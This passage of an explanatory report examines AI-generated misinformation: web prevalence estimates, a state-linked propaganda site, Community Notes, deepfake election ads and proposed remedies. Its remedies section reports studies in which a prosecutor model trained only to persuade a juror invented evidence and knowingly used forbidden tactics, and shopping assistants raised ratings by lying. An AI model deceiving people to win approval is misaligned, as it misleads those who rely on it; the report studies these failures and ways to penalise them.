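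true share = (flagged share − false-positive rate) / (detection rate − false-positive rate)

where the detection rate is the share of AI-written pages that the detector catches. If Graphite's detector catches 90% (an assumed figure) and wrongly flags 1.8%, a flagged share of 50% implies a true share of about 55%. Errors of this size hardly matter when AI text is common, but they matter a great deal when it is rare. In 2026, Pew's detector flagged 0.76% of pages on American government sites. In January 2021, nearly two years before ChatGPT, it had already flagged 0.41% of such pages, according to Pew Research Center's *How much of the internet is written with AI* (2026). More than half of the government pages it flags now could therefore be mistakes. On .com sites the share rose from 1.09% to 9.35%, which error can't explain.

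So AI writes a large share of new web text, but none of these estimates measures how much of it is false. Much of it may be harmless advice about plumbing or holidays.

DC Weekly, a Russian-linked website, posed as an American news outlet with invented journalists. Until September 2023, it copied stories from partisan and Russian sites almost word for word. It then began using an OpenAI model to rewrite stories, often from Fox News or Russian state media, with a slant against Ukraine and the Democrats. *Generative propaganda: Evidence of AI's impact from a state-backed disinformation campaign* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) dates the switch using parts of the model's instructions that sometimes appeared in the published articles.

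Wack and colleagues studied 22,889 articles from April to November 2023. After the switch, the site published 2.4 times as many articles a day as in its busiest earlier period. They compared against that period because output had slumped in the two months before the switch, and using those months as the baseline would have made the increase look larger. Something else, such as the number of staff, may have changed at the same time.

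They also conclude that the site covered a wider range of topics, because a measure of topic diversity rose from 0.29 to 0.45. They call this almost a doubling, but it is an increase of 55%. The measure averages how many topics each article mixes together, so it could rise even if the site covered no more subjects overall. Better evidence of a wider range is that the site began to draw on mainstream outlets, using AI to add the slant it wanted to their stories.

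But propaganda was already fairly cheap to produce. In 2016, Russia's Internet Research Agency needed a team of 400 to publish almost 1,000 items a week, according to *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations*. DC Weekly averaged about 650 articles a week over the eight months, and for most of that time it copied them.

Most of those articles were probably there to make the site look genuine. Its real purpose seems to have been to pass off a dozen or so invented stories, mainly about Ukrainian corruption, as news. One claimed that President Zelensky had bought luxury yachts. Tens of thousands of people, including members of Congress, repeated it on social media, so it may have had more effect than all the rewritten news on the site.

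### What people see

Web articles written by AI are much less visible than their number suggests. Particle.news reports in *Study Finds AI-Written Articles Now Roughly Equal Human Output Online* that Graphite found in an earlier study that people had written 86% of the articles in top Google results and 82% of those that chatbots cited. If AI writes half of all articles but only 14% of those in the top results, an AI-written article is about a sixth as likely to appear there as a human-written one. Age may explain some of the difference, since older articles have had longer to attract links.

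The best data for social media come from Community Notes, a system in which users of X write corrections to misleading posts. A note appears publicly only if raters with different perspectives find it helpful. In *Characterizing AI-Generated Misinformation on Social Media*, Drolsbach, Demirel and Pröllochs (2025) examined 82,076 posts that received such a note between January 2023 and January 2025. They used a language model to find notes whose writers said the post contained AI-made material. Those notes covered 6,024 posts, or 7.3% of the total.

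These posts received 40% more impressions than the others on average. An impression is one showing of a post, so a person who sees it twice counts twice. Together, the figures imply that AI-made posts had about 10% of the impressions in the sample, or roughly 17 billion out of 168 billion. When Drolsbach and colleagues adjusted for the author's following, the topic, the use of pictures and other differences, the advantage fell to 12%. Most of the extra exposure was therefore associated with factors that also help other posts, and the remaining 12% may have causes they didn't measure.

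The sample leaves out most of what people post. Its posts averaged about two million impressions each, so it is weak evidence about falsehoods that reach few people. It also misses the most convincing fakes. If nobody noticed that a video was synthetic, no note labelled it as such, and the post was either counted as ordinary misinformation or left out.

Chrysidis, Papadopoulos and Papadopoulos (2026), in *The Synthetic Media Shift*, extended the record to January 2026, looking only at images and videos:

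| Kind of misleading material | Images | Videos |
|---|---|---|
| Real, with a false description | 60.2% | 75.6% |
| Edited | 23.3% | 9.3% |
| Made with AI | 16.3% | 12.8% |

Comparing 16.3% with the earlier 7.3% would exaggerate the growth, because the earlier sample included posts without pictures. In that sample, the AI share works out at about 9% for posts with images and about the same for videos. The later study also includes notes that raters had not approved, so even this comparison is rough. Its monthly counts are better evidence of growth. AI-made posts rose steadily and tended to jump after companies released new image and video generators.

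Real pictures with false descriptions are still far more common, presumably because they take no effort to make. After American forces captured Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro, in January 2026, people shared a 2003 photograph of Saddam Hussein with a bag over his head as if it showed Maduro.

However, AI-made posts are over-represented among the most popular posts. Chrysidis and colleagues looked at the top 1% of posts by likes, reposts and replies each month. AI-made images were 1.56 times as common there as in the whole sample, and AI-made videos 1.25 times as common. Users mostly responded to these posts with likes, whereas real material with a false description drew relatively more replies and reposts.

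DFRLab's *AI-generated YouTube channels co-opt war coverage to farm nearly two billion views* (2026) describes a coordinated network of channels that cover the war in Ukraine with synthetic presenters, invented headlines and scripts written by language models. On 2 January, one of them claimed that a Russian attack had completely destroyed the port of Mykolaiv. The view count is very large for material of this kind, but a much smaller number of regular viewers could account for it, and it includes the network's whole output, some of which may be accurate.

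State operations seem to have done much worse. CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway the American midterms* reports that three China-linked groups of accounts on X, studied by the analysis firm Graphika, got most of their attention from within their own circles. Another firm, Alethea, found that the Russian operation Doppelgänger had used more than 150,000 posts and over 1,000 bots in early October to target American, Israeli and French elections. These figures measure effort and don't show that any voters paid attention.

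OpenAI's threat report of October 2026 describes a more successful approach. According to *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026), Iranian operatives used ChatGPT to invent seven reporters and placed almost 100 fabricated stories in small and medium-sized outlets around the world. Real outlets already have an audience, though nobody has published figures for how many people read the stories. Most of the stories concerned relations between the United States and Iran, and they appeared more often after the two countries went to war in February.

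A developer can see what an operator asks its model to write, but usually not who reads the result. It also can't see operators who run open models on their own computers. The threat reports are therefore good evidence that states use AI, but not of how much influence they gain from it.

On these figures, the network that used interest in a war to attract views reached far more people than the known state campaigns. This is to be expected if ranking systems favour content that holds attention, regardless of who made it, but an undetected campaign could change this comparison.

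### What people believe

Wack and colleagues tested whether AI had made DC Weekly's propaganda less convincing. They took ten of its articles about the war in Ukraine from before the site began using AI and ten from after, and showed them to 880 American adults, who rated their agreement with an article's main claim from 1 to 5. Both sets raised agreement substantially. The older articles were slightly more persuasive, but the difference could easily be chance, and people found the website equally credible in both cases.

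Wack and colleagues say this supports an earlier experiment by Goldstein and others. Goldstein's team interviewed 8,221 Americans and compared articles from covert Russian and Iranian campaigns with AI-generated versions, according to Stanford HAI's *How Persuasive Is AI-Generated Propaganda*.

If each article was about as persuasive as before, publishing 2.4 times as many could have increased the site's total influence by the same factor, but only if readership grew in step with output. The study has no data on readership and, as in the chatbot trials, people might never have read this material outside a survey.

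Much of the AI-made misinformation on X may not be very believable. A language model rated 77% of the AI-made posts in Drolsbach and colleagues' sample as low in believability, compared with 62% of the other misleading posts. AI-made posts were also nearly twice as likely to be about entertainment (19% against 10%) and less likely to be about politics (39% against 47%). Across the whole sample, less believable posts received more likes and impressions, which suggests that people often enjoy a fake without believing it.

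These ratings probably understate how convincing AI fakes are, because the model was told that users had flagged every post as misleading. The sample also excludes any fakes that fooled everyone, since nobody would have flagged them. Viewers were not asked what they believed, so the share deceived could be small or large.

### Votes in 2024 and 2026

People expected the 2024 American election to be the "first AI election", according to The Fulcrum's *AI Disinformation Could Be One of the Biggest Threats* (2026). Kapoor and Narayanan's review of 78 deepfakes from that year's elections, described earlier, looked at what the fakes cost to make and couldn't show how many votes they changed.

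Two years later there was much more to study. The Wesleyan Media Project, a research group that tracks political advertising, counted advertisements that campaigns had made or altered with AI. Its first two counts are in *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion* (2026) and *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026), and CNA gives the last:

| Date in 2026 | AI advertisements found | Spending on them |
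|---|---|---|
| 28 May | 33 | At least $19.7 million |
| 4 September | 164 | Just under $80 million |
| Last weekend before the vote | Close to 300 | Over $187 million |

The project's figure for 2024 was about $50,000. Some of the increase may reflect a more thorough search, since the project called this line of analysis new in May 2026. It found the advertisements through news reports, disclaimers and its own monitoring, and says it surely missed some. Earlier, when it had counted 220 advertisements, only about a quarter disclosed their use of AI, according to Jewish Exponent's *When Seeing Isn't Believing*.

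Many of these advertisements used AI to create obvious caricatures. One showed the Michigan Senate candidate Abdul El-Sayed and other left-wing politicians in Greek armour, hiding inside a Trojan horse. Others were more deceptive, such as one that showed Rebecca Cooke, a congressional candidate in Wisconsin, saying contemptuous things about voters that she had never said.

More than 90% of the money supported Republicans, and many of them lost, including the opponents of El-Sayed and of James Talarico in Texas. Strategists from both parties said afterwards that the ads were neither pivotal nor memorable, according to KPBS's *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (2026). A voter in Dallas remembered thinking "this is so clearly fake" but couldn't recall any details.

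These verdicts rest mostly on who won, which is weak evidence. Polls had predicted a Democratic landslide. If a fake advertisement cut a candidate's winning margin from six percentage points to five, it would have worked, but nobody would notice. Campaigns may also have spent most in races they were already losing. And people can forget an advertisement while keeping the bad impression it gave them.

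A party could test whether AI advertisements sway votes more than conventional ones by randomly assigning television markets to get one or the other, with the same message, and comparing the votes. Without such a test, the midterms rule out a dramatic effect, but a small one is quite possible. The same is true of foreign interference. American intelligence agencies found attempts by Russia, Iran and others that appeared minimal overall, but researchers told CNA that some operations may not have come to light. Two weeks after the vote, Bode and Groome (2026) wrote in *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* that fundamental questions about the technology's effectiveness remain.

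### Doubting what is real

Fakes can do harm even if nobody believes them, because they give people a reason to dismiss real evidence. Suppose a resident thinks there is a 10% chance that her city's mayor takes bribes, and then sees a video that shows him taking one. She can't tell real videos from fakes. When fakes were hard to make, she might have put the chance of such a video appearing at 20% if he was corrupt and 0.5% if he was honest. The video would then be 40 times as likely if he was corrupt, so her estimate should rise to about 82%.

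Now suppose AI makes fakes so easy to make that there is a 10% chance of someone faking such a video, whether or not the mayor is corrupt. The chance of seeing at least one video is then 28% if he is corrupt (20% plus a tenth of the remaining 80%) and 10% if he is honest. A video is only 2.8 times as likely if he is corrupt, so her estimate should rise to just 24%. She has reasoned correctly and believed nothing false, but a genuine recording has lost most of its value as evidence, which benefits a corrupt mayor.

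People could easily come to think fakes are common even if they are still rare, and would then be too sceptical of genuine content. A University of California San Diego centre, cited by KPBS, reported that about 61% of Americans were concerned that misleading deepfakes had affected the midterms, including 66% of Republicans and 58% of Democrats. This level of worry is much higher than the evidence about the fakes' effect would justify.

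Asking a chatbot whether a picture is real may make matters worse. According to Ahmed, the Brennan Center found in 2026 that most popular chatbots couldn't identify AI-made images, audio or video, even when they had made the material themselves. Chrysidis and colleagues tested six detection systems on about 21,700 images from X, half AI-made and half real but falsely described. The most accurate, OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, caught 55% of the AI-made images and wrongly labelled 15% of the real ones AI-made. If 16% of the pictures people ask about are AI-made, the same share as among flagged images on X, nearly six in ten of the images it labelled AI-made would be real.

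Detection systems are also getting worse at catching new fakes. One specialised detector caught 75% of AI-made images from early 2023 but only 39% of those from late 2025. As fakes improve, counts based on what users spot will probably miss more of them.

The loss of trust remains largely unmeasured. Saifuddin Ahmed of Nanyang Technological University, who has studied deepfakes in several countries, told CNA that the gradual loss of trust in institutions is a bigger threat than changed votes, and that election results can't measure it. He may be right, but people have many other reasons to distrust institutions, so a fall in trust wouldn't show that AI had caused it.

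An experiment could test whether seeing deepfakes makes people better at spotting fakes or makes them distrust recordings in general. Researchers would give a random half of the participants several weeks of ordinary exposure to labelled deepfakes, then show everyone a mixture of real and fake recordings of politicians. If the exposed group believed fewer of the fakes and just as many of the real recordings, they would have become better at telling the two apart. If they believed fewer of both, and especially if they rejected real recordings that embarrassed their own party, the deepfakes would have reduced trust in true evidence without deceiving anyone.

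## Can truthfulness be restored, and who decides what is true?

Developers can try to restore truthfulness by changing what they reward models for, platforms by changing what they show, and governments by setting rules. Each remedy needs a person or a procedure to judge which statements are true. This is easy for claims about a ballot deadline but much harder for claims about the effects of a policing policy.

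### Penalising false persuasion

The easiest remedy is to instruct the model to be accurate. In experiments by Costello and colleagues, this instruction made GPT-4o much less effective at promoting conspiracy theories. They describe the instruction as a proof of concept, and a propagandist could delete it.

Wei and colleagues looked for something more durable. In their courtroom game, training a prosecutor only to persuade a juror had taught it to invent evidence. They tried three ways of preventing this:

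1. **Guidance.** The prosecutor's instructions defined 31 acceptable tactics and 11 forbidden ones, such as giving false information or telling the juror what to conclude.
2. **Clean demonstrations.** Before training for persuasion, the prosecutor learned to imitate 614 sets of arguments that used no forbidden tactics. Either the untrained prosecutor or a stronger model, GPT-5.4-mini, had written them.
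3. **Penalties.** The model that played the juror also checked each game for forbidden tactics, and the prosecutor lost reward for each one it had used.

Guidance and demonstrations reduced the forbidden tactics at first, but the effect faded as the prosecutor trained for persuasion. Its written reasoning sometimes showed that it knew which tactics were forbidden, and it used them anyway. Penalties worked better because they changed the reward itself. Leaving out a small bonus for correct formatting, the new reward was

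reward = rise in the juror's probability of conviction − 0.3 × number of forbidden tactics used

An invented witness therefore paid off only if it raised the juror's probability by more than 30 percentage points. The table shows the changes after 200 training steps, apparently measured against the models before training:

| Remedy | Forbidden tactics, smaller model | Forbidden tactics, larger model | Persuasive effect, smaller model | Persuasive effect, larger model |
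|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guidance and penalties | −57% | −55% | +27% | +26% |
| Guidance, penalties and GPT-5.4-mini's demonstrations | −72% | −61% | +31% | +49% |

Before training, the two models moved a stubborn juror by 49 and 37 points, and training for persuasion alone raised both figures to 86. If the gains in the table start from the same figures, the models trained with all three remedies moved the juror by about 64 and 55 points. That is roughly three-quarters and two-thirds of the 86 points, but only about 40% of what training for persuasion had added, so a company that sells persuasion might lose revenue by using the remedies.

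Most of the improvement came from less bullying of the juror. Inventing and distorting evidence proved harder to reduce, perhaps because the penalty depended on whether a tactic appeared in a game and not on how often it appeared. After the first invented fact, the prosecutor could add others without further penalty. Penalising each false claim might work better, though it would also penalise true claims that the checker wrongly marked as false.

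Wei and colleagues also trained prosecutors to recognise their own fabrications. The models became almost perfect at this, yet used forbidden tactics about as often as before, because the reward still depended only on convincing the juror. Penalties reduced the use of these tactics but did not make the models significantly better at spotting fabrications. Without a penalty, better detection may even turn honest errors into lies, since the model now recognises that a claim is invented and makes it anyway.

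The main objection is that the checker had a complete list of the evidence, and no such list exists for most political arguments. The prosecutors may also have learned to evade this particular checker, which both set the penalties and counted the tactics afterwards. Human reviewers agreed with 95% of its verdicts on 30 games, but they were reviewing verdicts it had already given.

### Asking people after they know the outcome

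Developers can also collect ratings after users have seen the outcome, a method called *hindsight feedback*. Liang and colleagues found that shoppers had far fewer regrets when an assistant had been trained this way. An assistant can raise an immediate rating by lying, because that rating depends on how good the shopper expects the product to be. A later rating depends more on the product.

Waiting for real outcomes is slow, and letting people make bad purchases to train a model would be unethical. Liang and colleagues therefore had a model predict each outcome, for instance that a television bought for its 8K screen lacks one. The prediction depends on what the customer bought, not on what the assistant said about it, so the assistant has much less to gain from raising false hopes. Liang and colleagues argue that this holds even if the predictions contain mistakes. The benefits also extended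 slightly beyond shopping. On a general hallucination test, where higher is better, the model scored 0.44 before training, 0.43 after training on immediate ratings and 0.50 after training on hindsight.

Voters can seldom observe an outcome that settles a political question, but a developer could show raters the facts before they choose. In the earlier invented example of the city where people wrongly believed that crime had doubled, 20% of raters knew the figures, and training made the assistant give the false answer 86% of the time. Showing the figures to one in ten of the other raters would raise the informed share to 28%. The false answer would then lose slightly more than half of its comparisons, and after the same training, the assistant would give it about 15% of the time. The change is this large because the raters are almost evenly split.

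Someone still has to choose the facts that raters see. If the official figures are wrong, or the simulating model has learned a common misconception, training will pass the error on to every user.

### Agreement between opponents

X's Community Notes system doesn't rely on an official source, since it publishes a user's note only when raters who usually disagree both find it helpful. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, named after the system's original title, described the formula behind it:

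predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n

A rating of 1 means the rater finds the note helpful, and 0 means unhelpful. The first term, μ, is the general tendency to call notes helpful, and i_u is the leniency of rater u. The last term multiplies the rater's viewpoint, f_u, by the note's, f_n, and is positive if the rater and note lean the same way. The remaining term, i_n, is the note's appeal after allowing for raters' viewpoints, and the system uses it as the note's score.

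Nobody tells the system how raters vote. It works out their viewpoints from past ratings, and these turn out to match political ideology closely.

Suppose two notes appear under the false post about crime in the invented city. To keep the arithmetic simple, left-leaning raters have a viewpoint of −1 and right-leaning ones +1, μ is 0.5 and all raters are equally lenient:

| Note | Helpful to left-leaning raters | Helpful to right-leaning raters | Helpful overall | Note's viewpoint (f_n) | Note's score (i_n) |
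|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The mayor's enemies are lying again" | 8 of 8 | 0 of 2 | 80% | −0.5 | 0 |
| "Police figures show a 3% fall" | 4 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 70% | −0.1 | 0.2 |

For the first note, the formula predicts 0.5 + 0 + 0.5 = 1 on the left and 0.5 + 0 − 0.5 = 0 on the right, so viewpoint accounts for all of its support. For the second, it predicts 0.8 and 0.6, which requires a score of 0.2. A simple vote would favour the first note, while Community Notes favours the second. The real system also pulls the scores of notes with few ratings towards zero.

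Notes chosen this way can be useful as well as popular. In survey experiments, Wojcik and colleagues found that the notes improved people's understanding of misleading posts about as much as journalists' fact-checks had in other studies. People on Twitter who saw the notes were also less likely to share the posts. X's own staff cite a study in which 97% of the notes examined about Covid-19 and vaccines were entirely accurate (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026, *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*).

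*Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online* (2025) found that notes reduced views, reposts, likes and replies, especially when they appeared soon after the post. Miller and colleagues put the fall in reposts after a note appears at 46%. But a note can't undo earlier reposts. If, hypothetically, 80% of a post's reposts came before the note, a 46% fall in the rest would reduce the total by only about 9%.

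### Notes written by AI

Since September 2025, X has let outsiders and its own staff run AI programs that write notes. Human raters still decide which notes appear. According to Miller and colleagues, X's own program wrote 41% of all proposed notes in June 2026, and 52% of those that raters judged helpful enough to display. Its notes took up only 22% of raters' work, partly because the program deletes notes that are doing badly.

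The daily number of displayed notes grew by 86% in about a year. Miller and colleagues describe the AI notes as an addition to what people write, but their figures suggest that this isn't quite true. If X's program writes 52% of a total that is now 1.86 times as large, human writers and other AI programs together write about 0.89 times the original total (0.48 × 1.86). They may therefore be producing about 11% fewer displayed notes than people alone did before. This estimate is rough because the two figures come from different months, but the gain in coverage is large either way.

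Li and Bakker (2026) provide evidence from outside the company in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*. Their program published 1,614 notes on X from November 2025 to January 2026, and they compared these with 1,332 human notes on the same posts. Raters could see which notes came from AI. The AI notes became visible less often (13% against 18%), but they usually arrived later, so fewer people had the chance to rate them. In a fairer comparison that included only raters who had judged every note on a post, the AI notes scored slightly higher (0.21 against 0.18).

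Li and Bakker conclude that AI notes appeal across the political spectrum. But in their model with three political groups, neutral and left-leaning raters scored AI notes about 10 points higher than human notes on a scale of 0 to 100, while right-leaning raters scored them only about 1 point higher. The study measured whether people found the notes helpful, which isn't the same as whether the notes were true.

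X's program also trains on what raters approved in the past, so approval is again the proxy objective. But the approval has to come from people who disagree with each other, so flattering one side gains little. Raters could still approve a falsehood that both sides like. The company that steered Grok's answers also makes the models that write these notes, which is a good reason to keep the final decision with human raters.

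Those raters are in short supply. In February 2026, X introduced notes that Grok drafts and then revises using people's suggestions. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (De, Slaughter et al., 2026) studied all 19,146 versions of these notes up to May. The suggestions made the notes more helpful, especially when they challenged a draft's main claim. Yet the notes reached the public less often than those written by people alone or AI alone, mainly because too few people took part. AI can write many more notes, but each still needs about ten ratings to appear.

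### When one side rejects the truth

Community Notes works worst on questions that divide the parties. If every left-leaning rater finds an accurate note helpful and every right-leaning rater finds it unhelpful, the note scores 0 in the example above, the same as the partisan insult. A party can therefore keep a correction hidden by consistently rejecting it.

*Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026) suggests that some notes appear and then disappear as raters with different viewpoints turn against them. According to the paper, ideologically driven rating is a more plausible explanation than useful quality control, partly because most ratings of displayed notes are positive. Organised groups could do more damage. In the simulations of *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (2025), coordinated raters could completely suppress the helpful notes they targeted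 while leaving most others alone. The simulations depend on assumptions about how raters behave, and don't show how often such campaigns succeed on X.

Agreement between opponents is therefore good evidence that a note doesn't read as propaganda, but weaker evidence that it is true. Disagreement is poor evidence that the note is false. Platforms could use the method to choose which corrections to display, but a court or an election office can't determine a voting deadline by polling partisans.

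### Standards and labels

Evans and colleagues proposed a legal or industry standard for what AI systems may say. Since no system can avoid every error, they would target *negligent falsehoods*, statements that an AI system of the time should have recognised as unacceptably likely to be false. Some bodies would test systems before release, and others would judge complaints about the systems' statements afterwards.

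The audit of election answers described earlier shows how this might work. Five of the six models gave Arizona's old deadline for fixing a signature on a postal ballot. Since the sixth got it right, a complaints body could reasonably call the makers of the other five negligent. All six models made mistakes about misdated envelopes in Pennsylvania, so their makers could say that no system of the time did better. The body would then have to decide whether a careful web search would have found the ruling, because a standard based only on what rivals achieve would excuse carelessness shared by the whole industry.

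Large companies can afford testing more easily than small ones, and developers who fear complaints might make assistants refuse to answer useful questions. The most serious objection, which Evans and colleagues raise themselves, is that a government or company could capture the body that decides what counts as false.

Existing laws mostly avoid deciding what is true. The European Union's AI Act requires companies to put machine-readable marks on AI-made text, images, audio and video. People who publish deepfakes must disclose that the content is AI-made. The same applies to AI-written text on matters of public interest, unless someone has reviewed the text and takes editorial responsibility for it. The 2026 amendments, known as the Omnibus, gave companies with systems already on the market a few more months to add the marks but kept the basic duties.

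Labels tell people where material came from, which helps with a cloned voice or a fake video. They don't help with a real photograph that has a false caption, which is still the most common kind of misleading image in Community Notes. They also add little to a chatbot's answer, because the user already knows it comes from AI. Anonymous propagandists can ignore the duty to label, so readers may come to trust unlabelled material more than they should.

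More than half of US states have laws on deceptive AI-made election material, but these can conflict with free speech. In August 2025, a federal judge struck down two California laws. He found that one, which restricted deceptive election content, violated the First Amendment. The other required platforms to remove or label such content, which conflicted with the federal law that shields platforms from liability for what users post.

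States have done less about sycophancy. Dozens of attorneys general wrote to AI companies in December 2025 demanding protection against sycophantic and delusional answers, but their letter created no new legal duty. California's law on companion chatbots covers disclosure and suicide risk but doesn't require answers to be accurate.

The federal government has gone further, but only for the models it buys. President Trump's executive order of July 2025, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", directs agencies to buy language models that are "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral. Under the order, models should answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty, and developers shouldn't deliberately build in partisan judgements. The order lists diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of ideological dogma. Suppliers can show compliance by disclosing documents such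 as system prompts and test results.

Publishing prompts is a cheap way to make steering more visible, and the order doesn't stop companies from selling other models to the public. But the order's example of bias comes from only one political side, which shows how hard it is to keep politics out of a neutrality rule. A company that depends on government contracts may also change its public assistant to please officials, since maintaining two versions costs more.

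### Measuring even-handedness

Auditors can mark a deadline right or wrong, but nobody can do that with a view on whether taxes are too high. Companies instead test whether an assistant treats each side alike. OpenAI and Anthropic both published such tests in late 2025, and both had language models do the marking:

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | About 500, on 100 topics, worded from strongly liberal to strongly conservative | 1,350 pairs of requests from opposing political sides |
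| What the grader looks for | Personal opinions, one-sided coverage, dismissing or intensifying the user's view, and unjustified refusals | Equal quality of help, recognition of opposing views, and refusals |
| What an answer is compared with | A standard of objectivity | The answer to the opposite request |

These standards can give different results. In Anthropic's test, two equally one-sided essays, one for each party, could score well for being equal in quality, though they would lose marks for ignoring the other view. OpenAI's test would mark down each essay separately, but this requires a judgement about what a balanced account looks like.

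OpenAI also estimated that less than 0.01% of ChatGPT's replies in ordinary use showed signs of political bias. Most replies have nothing to do with politics, so the rate among political replies is higher. If one reply in 100 were political, up to 1% of political replies could show bias.

In *Poli-Bias*, Abboud, Djuhera and colleagues (2026) argue that the companies' methods often miss subtle differences in wording and reasoning. Their test describes an invented violation of international law, then swaps the two countries involved. If a model calls the same act a "security operation" for one country and an "invasion" for the other, the facts can't explain the difference. Another model scored each pair of answers from 0 (equal treatment) to 15.

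All seven openly available models tested treated countries in conflict or political tension less equally than fictional or uncontested ones, by 0.5 to 2.1 points. Some differences arose because a model refused to discuss the scenario, or rejected it as untrue, for only one of the countries. But rewording the opening sentence also changed the answers, and swapping the countries raised the score by only 1.24 points more than that did. Abboud and colleagues didn't test the companies' main commercial models, so they have shown that such bias exists, but not how much of it ChatGPT or Claude has.

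Swapping names works because the invented facts are identical. Real political disputes are seldom so symmetrical, so neutrality can become false balance. Suppose eight facts suggest that a policing policy worked and two suggest that it didn't, and each is 1.5 times as likely to turn up if the side it supports is right. Someone who starts at 50% and hears all ten should end up about 92% sure that the policy worked (odds of 1.5⁶, or about 11 to 1). If an assistant presents two facts from each side, that person stays at 50%. The answer contains nothing false and gives each side equal space, but it hides how strong the evidence is.

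Dropping the goal of balance altogether would also be a mistake, because an assistant that thinks the evidence settles a question may be wrong, or may treat a dispute about values as one about facts. It would be better to test whether the assistant applies the same standard of evidence to both sides, even if one side's claims then hold up better. Graders would need to know the evidence rather than simply count arguments, and people who reject the evidence will still call the result biased.

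### Who should decide?

People can fear censorship without thinking that truth is relative. Governments are parties to many of the disputes that a truthfulness rule would cover, such as whether a war is going well or whether officials counted votes fairly. Even if careful people write the law, their successors may use it differently. If every assistant had to follow one official account, an error in that account would reach everyone at once, and any assistant that exposed it would be breaking the rule. This argument is strongest for new or disputed claims, where even honest experts can be wrong.

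People who want standards reply that companies already decide what assistants say by choosing the raters, writing the system prompts and setting the weights in a ranking formula. Without an outside standard, ratings and engagement still determine anything the company doesn't check. Musk could have Grok's answers changed overnight, and the people who relied on them had no say. With a public rule, people could at least criticise its wording and appeal against decisions made under it.

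Both arguments are sound, but they apply best to different claims. Voting deadlines are officially recorded, and a mistake about one can stop someone from voting, so the case for a binding standard is strong and the risk of censorship is small. Whether a tax is fair is a matter of values, and no public body should rule on it. The hardest questions, such as whether a policy reduced crime, fall between these two. For these, requiring companies to show their sources, describe the uncertainty and publish their prompts is safer than requiring a particular conclusion. Several independent organisations could then check the answers, so that no single one decided what is true.

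People still disagree about which questions are factual. "Postal voting invites fraud" could be a claim about the number of proven cases, or a judgement that even a small risk is too high. Each party has reason to choose the reading that suits it. A checker can limit this problem by giving the number of cases and letting voters decide how much risk is acceptable.
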